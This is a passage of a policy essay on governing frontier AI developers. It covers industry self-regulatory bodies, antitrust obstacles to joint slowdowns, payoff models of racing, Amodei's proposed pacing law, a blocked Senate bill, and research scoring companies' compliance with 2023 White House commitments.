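The nuclear industry is the more encouraging example. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, and that year the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO sends experienced staff to inspect and grade each plant. King and Lenox report that Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

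Rees thought INPO had several advantages over Responsible Care. It had fewer members, and government regulation had already weakened competition between them. INPO could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

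Nuclear operators also share liability. Private insurers will cover only about $500 million, according to Thomas. If an accident costs more than that, federal law makes the operators of all the other reactors contribute. A badly run plant is therefore a direct financial risk to its competitors, which gives them a reason to want it inspected. Chemical companies shared a reputation, but each paid for its own accidents.

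| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Thomas's AI body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | About 180 | Dozens | Perhaps a dozen |
| Competition between members | Strong | Weak | Very strong |
| Who checks a member | The member itself | INPO's inspectors | The body's examiners |
| Penalty for poor performance | Expulsion, which the association never used | Pressure from other operators, or a report to the NRC | Fines, or suspension of a model |
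| Regulator that can step in | None attached to the programme | The NRC | The supervising agency |
| Shared liability | No | Yes | Not in the proposal |

Rees's case study can't separate INPO's effect from that of the NRC, which tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and no group of American reactors stayed outside INPO for comparison. Still, the experience of the two industries suggests that much of an industry body's effect comes from inspections and the presence of a regulator.

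Thomas's AI body would have both, but it would lack two of INPO's advantages. Most nuclear operators at the time sold electricity in protected territories and lost little if another company moved faster, while frontier developers compete for the same customers. And if one developer's model caused a disaster, the others might suffer from public anger and new laws, but they wouldn't have to help pay the victims, as nuclear operators would. An AI body would therefore need to rely more on penalties than INPO did, unless Congress also made developers share liability.

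### Why an agreement to slow down can be illegal

Antitrust law is one reason the chemical association was so lenient. As King and Lenox note, it often restricts how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement. The problem is worse for AI companies, because the safety measure some of them most want to agree on is a slowdown.

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most such agreements against their harms, but they treat a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever the reason for them. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause looks like a limit on output, since the companies would agree not to develop and release products.

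A court that did weigh benefits against harms might still refuse to count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act rests on the assumption that competition is good. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to arguments about catastrophic AI risks, but a company's lawyers have to consider the possibility of years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiff's loss.

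The legal risk of a pause depends on how it is designed. A company that pauses on its own has made no agreement, so it faces little legal risk. A contract under which all developers stop when one model fails a safety test is much riskier. Developers could instead each sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and decide when developers must pause. Felstead considers this easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold up another's product. But the features that would make a pause credible, such as firm commitments, verification and consequences for cheating, are also good evidence of an agreement.

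### The waiver request and the subscribers' lawsuit

On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. He asked the government to mediate between the companies, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Sam Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal requirements but that the companies needn't wait for an exemption or a new law to start work. Each may be right about a different kind of work, since companies can publish their test methods without much legal risk, but a joint delay would carry more.

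Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies that make these chatbots in federal court in California, on behalf of subscribers nationwide. Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis had publicly supported Amodei's proposals on the day he made them. The plaintiffs say this amounted to an illegal agreement, and that slower progress would make their subscriptions worth less. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking for regulation or an exemption.

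Public expressions of support are much weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed contract. But the lawsuit shows that talking about a slowdown is enough to get a company sued, and companies are also cautious about less drastic forms of cooperation. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified about distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. American companies accuse Chinese ones of doing this on a large scale. According to Just Security, Meserole said the Forum's members had been wary of even discussing how to detect distillation and had not discussed how to stop it.

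The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026), which Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July, would protect companies that share information about serious AI security risks or jointly delay a model because of them. The companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and notify the Justice Department before any joint delay. Price-fixing and boycotts would stay illegal. The Just Security article supports the bill, which its writers helped to develop. Some senators also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

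Opponents suspect that the largest companies want protection from competition. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an antitrust exemption for them. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), questioned the companies' sincerity in September (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). In October the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

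In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of antitrust experts' answers on whether AI companies need special treatment. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought government guidance would help. This could include letters telling companies in advance whether the Justice Department objects to a plan. One respondent warned that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that harm competition. Another thought the best policy was to regulate AI directly. The Chamber didn't say how many experts replied, so "most" could mean a handful of people.

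Guidance would reassure some company lawyers, but as Just Security points out, it wouldn't stop states or private plaintiffs from suing, and private plaintiffs brought the September case. A statute that required developers to stop under set conditions would protect them much better, because obeying the law isn't a conspiracy. FINRA can hold more than 3,000 competing firms to common standards for a similar reason. This is probably the best argument for a supervised body over a voluntary one, since only the supervised body could safely punish a member for releasing a model too early.

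Thomas also suggests a temporary route that needs no new law. The president could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor agreements between companies and shield them from antitrust claims. But that would require a president who wanted the companies to coordinate.

### Would the members write weak rules?

Companies that write their own rules may make them easy to meet, or hard to meet only for newcomers. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace...*, draws on the history of finance to argue that industry bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

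FINRA's own history gives some support to this worry. In 1994 researchers noticed that Nasdaq dealers rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept trading costs high for investors. The dealers belonged to FINRA's predecessor, which was supposed to police them. In 1996 the SEC took action against the predecessor, which had to give people from outside the industry a majority on its board. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that FINRA has now asked the SEC to let industry representatives hold the majority again, so a safeguard adopted after a scandal may not last once people forget what happened.

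Thomas replies that companies already influence AI policy through private lobbying, and that an industry body would at least do it in public. He would give independent members a majority of two or three on the board, and require each new independent member to win the support of both the independent and the industry members. The agency could also demand a rule by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the industry's version was inadequate. He thinks members would support enforcement because they want their rivals inspected. Training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars, so he expects compliance costs to make little difference to newcomers.

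The argument about rivals works when a rule burdens one company more than another. It doesn't work for a test so easy that every member passes, because that would suit all of them. The agency's power to write its own rule is a better safeguard, because it resembles the threat the NRC posed to nuclear operators. But the agency would need people who can recognise a weak test and leaders willing to act on what they find. Thomas himself notes that the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. Under a president who has promised never to stifle the industry, members would have little reason to fear the agency's intervention.

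Thomas considers the board the best protection against political pressure because the president couldn't remove its members. He concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same advantages, including industry funding, faster rule-making and freedom from government pay scales. He prefers an industry body because Congress has given such bodies that combination several times, in fields such as finance and electricity, but has never given it to an agency that regulates directly.

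## The case for binding rules on every developer

Thomas wants the companies to write safety rules and a public agency to approve them. Supporters of statutory oversight agree that the rules must cover every competitor, but they want a legislature to set the main duties and an agency to fill in the detail. They argue that one company's restraint does little good unless its rivals share it, because the rivals can still build the dangerous model and may also take the careful company's customers.

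According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36*, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley argued in the Economist that AI companies can't be trusted to govern themselves, and that governments must regulate AI safety as they regulate safety in other industries. They came to this view after serving on the board of OpenAI, which was controlled by a nonprofit so that directors could put its mission ahead of profit. In November 2023 they and two other directors dismissed Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman was back within days, and both women left the board. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, agrees with them. It considers safety frameworks one useful layer of defence but calls them "voluntary and unenforceable", and it expects the profit motive to weaken safety practices even at well-meaning companies.

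Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in November that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public, even if Anthropic and most of its competitors operate safely. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) also quotes his warning that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

### Two companies in a race

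A small example shows why a company might race even if it would prefer that nobody did. Two developers each choose whether to race or to be careful, which means long tests and some delay. The numbers are illustrative scores for how well each company does, and only their order and the gaps between them matter.

| | Company B is careful | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
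| **Company A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by racing. Racing is worth 1 more in both cases, so A should race whatever it expects B to do. B faces the same payoffs, so both companies race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by being careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Wildeford described, and a promise to be careful doesn't change the payoffs if there is no penalty for breaking it.

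Now suppose a regulator catches a racing company with probability *p* and fines it *F*, so racing costs *pF* on average. If A's rival is careful, A gets 4 − *pF* by racing and 3 by being careful. If A's rival races, A gets 1 − *pF* by racing and 0 by being careful. In both cases, A does better by being careful once *pF* exceeds 1.

If the regulator catches one racing company in four (*p* = 0.25), the fine has to be above 4. If it catches one in twenty (*p* = 0.05), the fine has to be above 20, which is five times the most a company can earn in the example. A legislature might balk at a fine that large, and a company might go bankrupt before paying it. Better detection is often more practical. A regulator that caught four in five would only need a fine above 1.25.

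A company that breaks a voluntary promise may also damage its reputation and, as one reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter pointed out, face claims that it misled customers or shareholders. These consequences can deter companies even without a regulator, but only if they are large enough and likely enough to outweigh the gain from racing.

### When trust could replace punishment

The result depends heavily on how much a company gains by racing against a careful rival. Suppose it gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because customers and good researchers avoid a reckless developer. If A expects B to be careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 2 by racing. If A expects B to race, A still does better by racing, which gets it 1 instead of 0. Both companies can therefore stay careful without any fine, but they can also both keep racing, and which happens depends on what each expects the other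 to do.

Suppose A thinks B will be careful with probability *q*. Care then brings A an average of 3*q*, and racing brings 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, so care is better if A trusts B enough to put *q* above one half. If A instead gets the original 4 for racing while B is careful, racing brings an average of 1 + 3*q*. That is always 1 more than care brings, so no amount of trust would be enough.

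Developers find it harder to trust each other when there are more of them. If one developer that races is enough to spoil the outcome for the others, a developer with five rivals needs to be more than 50% sure that all five will be careful. If the rivals choose independently, it needs to be about 87% sure of each one.

In this version, an outside evaluator who could show each company that the others were running their tests would raise *q*, and a company confident in its rivals would have no reason to race. Regulators might then need good access to verify compliance, but hardly any fines to enforce it.

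### Which version the evidence favours

Some of this autumn's events fit the version with trust. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI developers took only nine hours in September to support a slower pace. They had been feuding for years, so the speed suggests that some of them had been waiting for others to go first. OpenAI later disclosed that it had paused training its most capable models that month.

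Amodei also gives a reason to think that racing is less advantageous than it seems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that once a few recruits have done this, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", though he accepts that commercial competition also pushes companies in the opposite direction.

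Companies that voice support for binding rules have done less on their own than they recommend. Amodei wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) links the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants development to stop altogether, writes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that the inadequacy of the offer nearly left him speechless.

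Anthropic also put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It may have cost less than that suggests, because research on new models continued. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran the main proposals through its model of AI progress, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the median results:

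| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait after each new model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The group estimated that the six-week pretraining delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though it thinks the true figure is a little higher. These estimates are all very uncertain and come from people who want a much longer slowdown. But they suggest that the legal wait Amodei proposes would set a company back several times as much as the one Anthropic has adopted.

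Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models and is moving more than a hundred technical staff to safety and security work, steps that could be expensive. So companies do sometimes accept real costs alone. But for long delays, the evidence still favours the first version, in which companies do better by racing unless somebody punishes them for it. Anthropic blamed its competitors when it weakened its own framework, and no frontier developer has yet given up its place in the race in the hope that others would follow. For less demanding measures, such as letting evaluators in, the version with trust seems more accurate.

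The companies may also have different payoffs for racing, such as 2 for one and 4 for a more reckless competitor. The reckless one is enough to start the race, so rules have to deter whichever company is most tempted. The payoffs also leave out the harm an accident would do to other people, so the public could want the companies to take care even when both would rather race.

### Amodei's plan

Amodei published the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 30 November. It outlines a law for frontier companies with five elements, which Stanton and Lifland quote at length:

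1. **Risk assessments.** A company would assess a new frontier model each time it began training it or using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents. It would share sensitive details only with regulators or independent evaluators.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test every frontier model for dangers in biology and cybersecurity, for loss of control and for other threats to national security. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. It would have to follow a set procedure, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".
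3. **Embedded assessors.** Every frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access that its employees have, so that they could check whether its safety practices were adequate and worked as described.
4. **A speed limit.** A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The wait would begin at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it substantially. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human involvement or understanding.
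5. **Pacing the frontier.** An agency would block models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The fifth element replaces an idea Amodei floated in September, to cap the computing power that companies use for research into new capabilities. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei now prefers capability thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. Lifland prefers the cap. The choice depends partly on what officials can enforce. Thresholds are better targeted than a cap, but officials may not be able to apply them, because deciding whether safety has kept up with capability is harder than counting chips.

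Amodei rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, and he doesn't want to lose its benefits. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas.

Parts of the plan are less new than they may look to an American reader. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) points out that much of what Amodei asked for in September had already become law in Europe in August 2025. The power to halt a training run would be a much bigger change in the United States. Parekh thinks that this power, combined with the capability thresholds, amounts to "something close to a license to train".

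Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published their own essay on the same day. They want developers to agree on limits to how capable AI becomes relative to people, and to raise them only as developers prove their safeguards. But Parekh notes that their proposal has no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. In terms of the payoff example, Altman and Brockman rely on trust, while Amodei wants penalties in case trust fails.

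### What industry-wide oversight requires

The example and the plan point to six requirements. First, the rules must cover every developer above a threshold, since a fine can't deter a company the rules don't cover. If B is exempt and races while a fine keeps A careful, A gets 0 and B gets 4. A would then have good reason to lobby against the rules, move abroad or hide what it was doing.

How often the regulator catches developers who race depends on its access to evidence. These developers mostly skip tests, shorten reviews and start using models internally too early, and customers see none of this. A legal duty to report is not enough by itself. European law requires developers to report serious incidents to the EU AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models. But the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* finds that OpenAI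 did not report one incident in May 2026. The company has also not said whether it told the office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The institute partly attributes this to uncertainty about what the duty covers, so OpenAI may not have broken any rule.

Someone independent has to verify the evidence, because a company that grades itself can lower its own chance of getting caught. Hiring an outside auditor only partly solves this, because companies may pick the most lenient one. In a June policy framework, described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic proposed using evaluators with no financial ties to the developer and limiting the developer's choice among them through a rating and assignment system.

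Fines deter a company that expects to be around to pay them, but they can't recall stolen weights or undo a pandemic. The regulator therefore also needs the power to stop training, internal use or release before the harm occurs. It needs penalties as well, because companies could otherwise ignore its orders. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the media scholar Dave Karpf responds to Amodei's comparison between embedded assessors and bank examiners by arguing that bank regulators have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up.

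The sixth requirement is competent staff, because a regulator that fines careful companies by mistake needs larger fines to deter racing. Suppose the regulator in the example fines a careful company with probability *e*. Care then brings 3 − *eF* against a careful rival and racing brings 4 − *pF*, so care is better only if (*p* − *e*)*F* exceeds 1. With *p* at 0.25 and *e* at 0.05, the fine has to be above 5 instead of 4. If the regulator is as likely to fine a careful company as a racing one, no fine is large enough, and raising it only makes the mistakes more expensive.

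| Requirement | Joint Commitment | Amodei's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The six companies that signed | Every frontier company |
| Access to evidence | Whatever a company shows its auditor | Employee-like access for embedded assessors, and incident reports |
| Independent verification | An external auditor that the company engages | Government agencies, or testers they license |
| Power to stop an activity | None | The government can block training, internal use or release |
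| Penalties | None | Liability for harm; Anthropic's June framework adds civil penalties for false statements |
| Competent staff | No public body has a role | A "qualified agency" |

The order in which a government acquires these things also matters. In its review of OpenAI's proposals for federal rules, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the listed obligations are really a sequence with "unstated prerequisites". An agency that can't yet tell a good test from a bad one gains little from the power to demand test results, and could do harm with the power to block a model.

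### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it supervises, or when established companies shape the rules to keep competitors out. David Sacks called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits on frontier* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he had asked in September why companies needed the government's permission to slow down.

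The suspicion of regulatory capture is reasonable. Anthropic already has embedded assessors and could easily afford more compliance staff, while a new competitor would have to pay for both before it sold anything. If the law worked much like a licence to train models, the companies that already had one would benefit whenever the agency refused a newcomer. Amodei (2026) mentions in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic's support for regulation has drawn accusations of hype, "doomerism" and capture.

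But a company can profit from a rule that also protects the public, so its motives don't show whether the rule is good. The rule's terms are better evidence. A company trying to protect itself would normally want a federal law that overrode state laws and shielded it from lawsuits. Amodei asks for neither. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his view that complying with AI legislation shouldn't protect companies from liability. The waiting period would also apply to whichever company had just trained the strongest model, which is often Anthropic.

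Karpf distrusts Amodei as much as Sacks does but draws the opposite conclusion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he grants that Amodei is right about the commercial race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning it. He thinks Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests can't be aligned, so people outside the industry should control it. His conclusion follows more naturally from that distrust than Sacks's does, because companies that write their own rules don't need to capture a regulator.

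The payoff example also answers Sacks's question about permission. A company is free to slow down alone, but it may end up with 0 while its rival gets 4. It wants the government to provide some assurance that its rivals will slow down too, and antitrust law makes it risky for companies to arrange that themselves.

Sacks would rather discipline developers through product liability than through an approval regime, according to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). Liability needs no agency to predict which models are dangerous, and it puts the cost on whoever caused the harm. But it works badly for the worst cases. Victims may be unable to trace a cyberattack or an outbreak to a particular model, which makes *p* small, and a court can't collect more than the company owns, which limits *F*. For this reason, Amodei wants regulation in addition to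 liability, and Mowshowitz, often a critic of his, agrees that liability isn't enough alone.

### Small firms

Testing, auditing and reporting have fixed costs, which weigh more on a company with fifty employees than on Google. The usual answer is to exempt companies below a threshold. Amodei's plan covers only frontier companies, so a startup that builds a medical chatbot on someone else's model would have no new duties under it.

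Choosing the threshold is harder. A threshold based on revenue is easy to apply, but it would exempt a small company with a very capable model. One based on computing power can miss efficient developers, as Thomas admitted. One based on capability measures the right thing, but somebody has to test a model before knowing whether the rules apply to it. A cheap screening test for many developers, followed by full evaluation of the few that score highly, would reduce the burden. Some small firms at the frontier would still bear heavy costs, and they probably should, because a developer's small size does not make a dangerous model safer.

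### Foreign developers and open weights

American law can apply to a foreign company that sells in the United States, but it can't stop a laboratory in China from training a model. Open-weight models are even harder to regulate because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and no agency can recall the copies.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told PBS News that the United States can strengthen AI safety without losing the race to China (*Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety without losing race*, 2026). Amodei gives a similar answer, but he would also slow China down by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, cutting off Chinese companies' remote access to data centres, protecting model weights and cracking down on distillation.

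The size of the American lead limits how long American developers can slow down. According to Parekh, Amodei says the lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. If Lifland's estimates are about right, a wait of 60 to 90 days after each model could use up 3.5 to 5 months of it. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than this lead allows, so he wants an international agreement. The risk of losing the lead to China is therefore a good objection to a long slowdown in one country, but a much weaker objection to tests, audits and security rules, which take less time. Security rules also make it harder for China to steal what American companies build.

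The Center for AI Safety suggests another way to reach developers outside the rules. Training needs large numbers of scarce chips, so governments could put legal duties on chip designers, chipmakers and the cloud providers that rent out chips. These duties would help officials spot a large training run by an unregistered developer, but would do nothing about model weights that are already public.

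### Mistakes by the regulator

A regulator can approve a dangerous model or block a safe one, and the first mistake is easier to notice. A disaster after approval would end careers, while few people would hear about a treatment that a blocked model might have helped find. Officials may therefore become too cautious, although political pressure to stay ahead of China may also make them too lenient.

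Current methods for measuring risk make both mistakes likely. Lifland thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable given the state of the science. He supports the power to block models despite seeing "many huge problems" with it, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own products for the public. Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that nobody has defined what pacing would mean in practice, and that policymakers will reach for a flawed mechanism in a crisis unless someone develops better ones now.

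Published criteria, deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal would make a regulator's errors easier to correct. They would also have helped Anthropic this summer, when the government forced it to withdraw two models. An agency could reserve its strongest power for clear cases and respond to doubtful ones with more tests or a limited release. How often the regulator is right would still depend on its staff and its access to models.

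### The bill that one senator blocked

On 29 September, the day of the White House signing, Warner sought the Senate's unanimous consent for his bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. One objection is enough to defeat such a request (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks*). Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected, so the bill did not pass.

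The bill would have created an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Frontier developers would have had to adopt safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have had 30 days to report a safety or security incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security.

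Warner called the request "as pared down as possible". Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, asked whether companies heading for the largest share offerings in history would voluntarily regulate themselves when they could instead maximise the value of those offerings.

Cruz said he shared the concerns about safety but thought the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and he warned against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner". The complaint about haste had some merit, since the bill didn't yet have a number and Warner was asking the Senate to pass it without a recorded vote. Because there was no recorded vote, the episode shows little about how many senators supported the bill.

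Cruz was working on his own bill about catastrophic risks with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. A draft from Senate negotiators earlier that month went further than Warner's in some ways. It included a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, but would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The bipartisan talks had stalled by the morning of Cruz's objection (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). That same day, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called for mandatory testing of models before release, so the disagreement didn't follow party lines exactly.

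Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January, when Cruz will lose his chairmanship. A spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has said AI will be a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass. Overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in both houses, so a binding federal law before 2029 would need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

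## Whether companies keep their commitments

A binding federal law may be years away, so AI safety in the United States still depends heavily on developers keeping their promises. Of the joint promises, researchers have most thoroughly checked the eight commitments that companies made to the Biden administration in 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for public evidence that the companies had carried them out.

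### Scoring the White House commitments

Eight more companies joined the original seven in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken from the wording of the commitments. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents showed it had done what the indicator described, and 0 if they didn't. The researchers considered only what companies had disclosed by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

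Every indicator counts equally, so commitments with more indicators have more weight in a company's score. Public reporting has seven indicators and rewarding outsiders who report flaws has two, so public reporting counts three and a half times as much.

OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce scored about half. Most of the rest scored around 40%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The average is 52% in the abstract of the published conference version. Figures elsewhere in the paper and in its longer version go up to 54%, partly because Palantir and Scale AI have higher scores in the longer version.

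Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, with an average score of 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, including Meta, Nvidia and Apple, and the top three (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) earned two of the three possible points. The average is uncertain because a table in the longer version lists Palantir with full marks, which would raise it to 23%.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. Membership could earn a company two points for sharing information, but these are worth only 7 percentage points and explain little of the gap. The commitments also suit Forum members better. A firm that mostly runs other developers' models has few weights of its own to protect, and Wang and colleagues think it made little sense to ask every signatory for the same things.

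### How three companies earned their points

| Commitment | Points available | OpenAI | Anthropic | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Watermarks and similar tools | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
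| Research on harms to society | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **30** | **25** | **24** | **4** |

Apple earned four points out of 30, or 13%. It got one point each for belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, describing what its models could do, researching AI safety, and researching privacy.

The notes that Wang and colleagues published with the scores show that Apple came close to earning points in several places where it scored zero. Apple said it had red-teamed its models, but not which risks it had tested for. It described its methods of adversarial testing without giving the results. It paid outsiders to find flaws in its new cloud computing system, but not in its AI models. It also planned to label AI-generated images, but had published no evidence of doing so. Apple had signed only five months before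 the cut-off, while every other company had signed at least fifteen months before it.

Anthropic's score is a little inflated. The company made no audio or image models, so the researchers gave it all four points for watermarks by default. Without those four indicators, it would have 20 points out of 26, or 77%. Fourteen companies got full points for watermarks, many of them for the same reason. The eight that did make such models still averaged 84%, so watermarking seems to be one of the commitments companies have taken most seriously.

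### What public documents leave out

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which isn't the same as a broken promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company might guard its weights very well and say little about it, to avoid helping thieves. The 17% average is therefore good evidence that the public can't tell how well companies protect their weights, but only weak evidence that they protect them badly. But security probably doesn't justify all of the silence, because at least one company had published evidence on each of the three indicators for weight security, so the others could presumably have said more without much danger.

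The scores can also overstate how well companies kept their commitments. All sixteen got a point for joining a forum on AI safety because they belonged to the institute's consortium, regardless of what they did there. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms hides evidence of abuse. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even if the company undermined it elsewhere, because the commitment didn't define success.

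The scores also don't measure whether the commitments changed companies' behavior. Companies generally scored best on commitments that suited their business. Every company reported its models' capabilities, for example, but a company selling a model has reason to advertise those anyway. Only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, had an arrangement to share non-public information with the government, and none satisfied the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology.

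One way to find undisclosed compliance is to ask the companies. In December 2024, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, wrote to companies that had signed the White House commitments or a separate February 2024 accord on deceptive AI content in elections. It asked what specific actions they had taken and invited them to go through the commitments one by one.

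The replies show the limits of asking companies whether they have kept their commitments. Schrantz (2025), who answered for Amazon twelve days after the deadline, wrote at length about security, mostly about how Amazon encrypts its customers' data, but didn't explain how the company was keeping its promise to protect model weights. Google, unlike Amazon, answered point by point. On weights, it described a general security framework and a coalition it had helped to found, but gave no details about insider threats, which the commitment specifically mentions. Both companies also described real work, such as Google's watermarking tool and Amazon's tests with outside specialists. But a company that chooses its own examples will rarely choose one that shows a failure, and the Brennan Center had no power to demand documents.

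An earlier inquiry had a similar result. A year after the first seven companies signed, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked them about their progress, and six answered. According to Wang and colleagues, she found more evidence of red-teaming and watermarking than of information sharing or public reporting.

### The Seoul frameworks and the AI Safety Index

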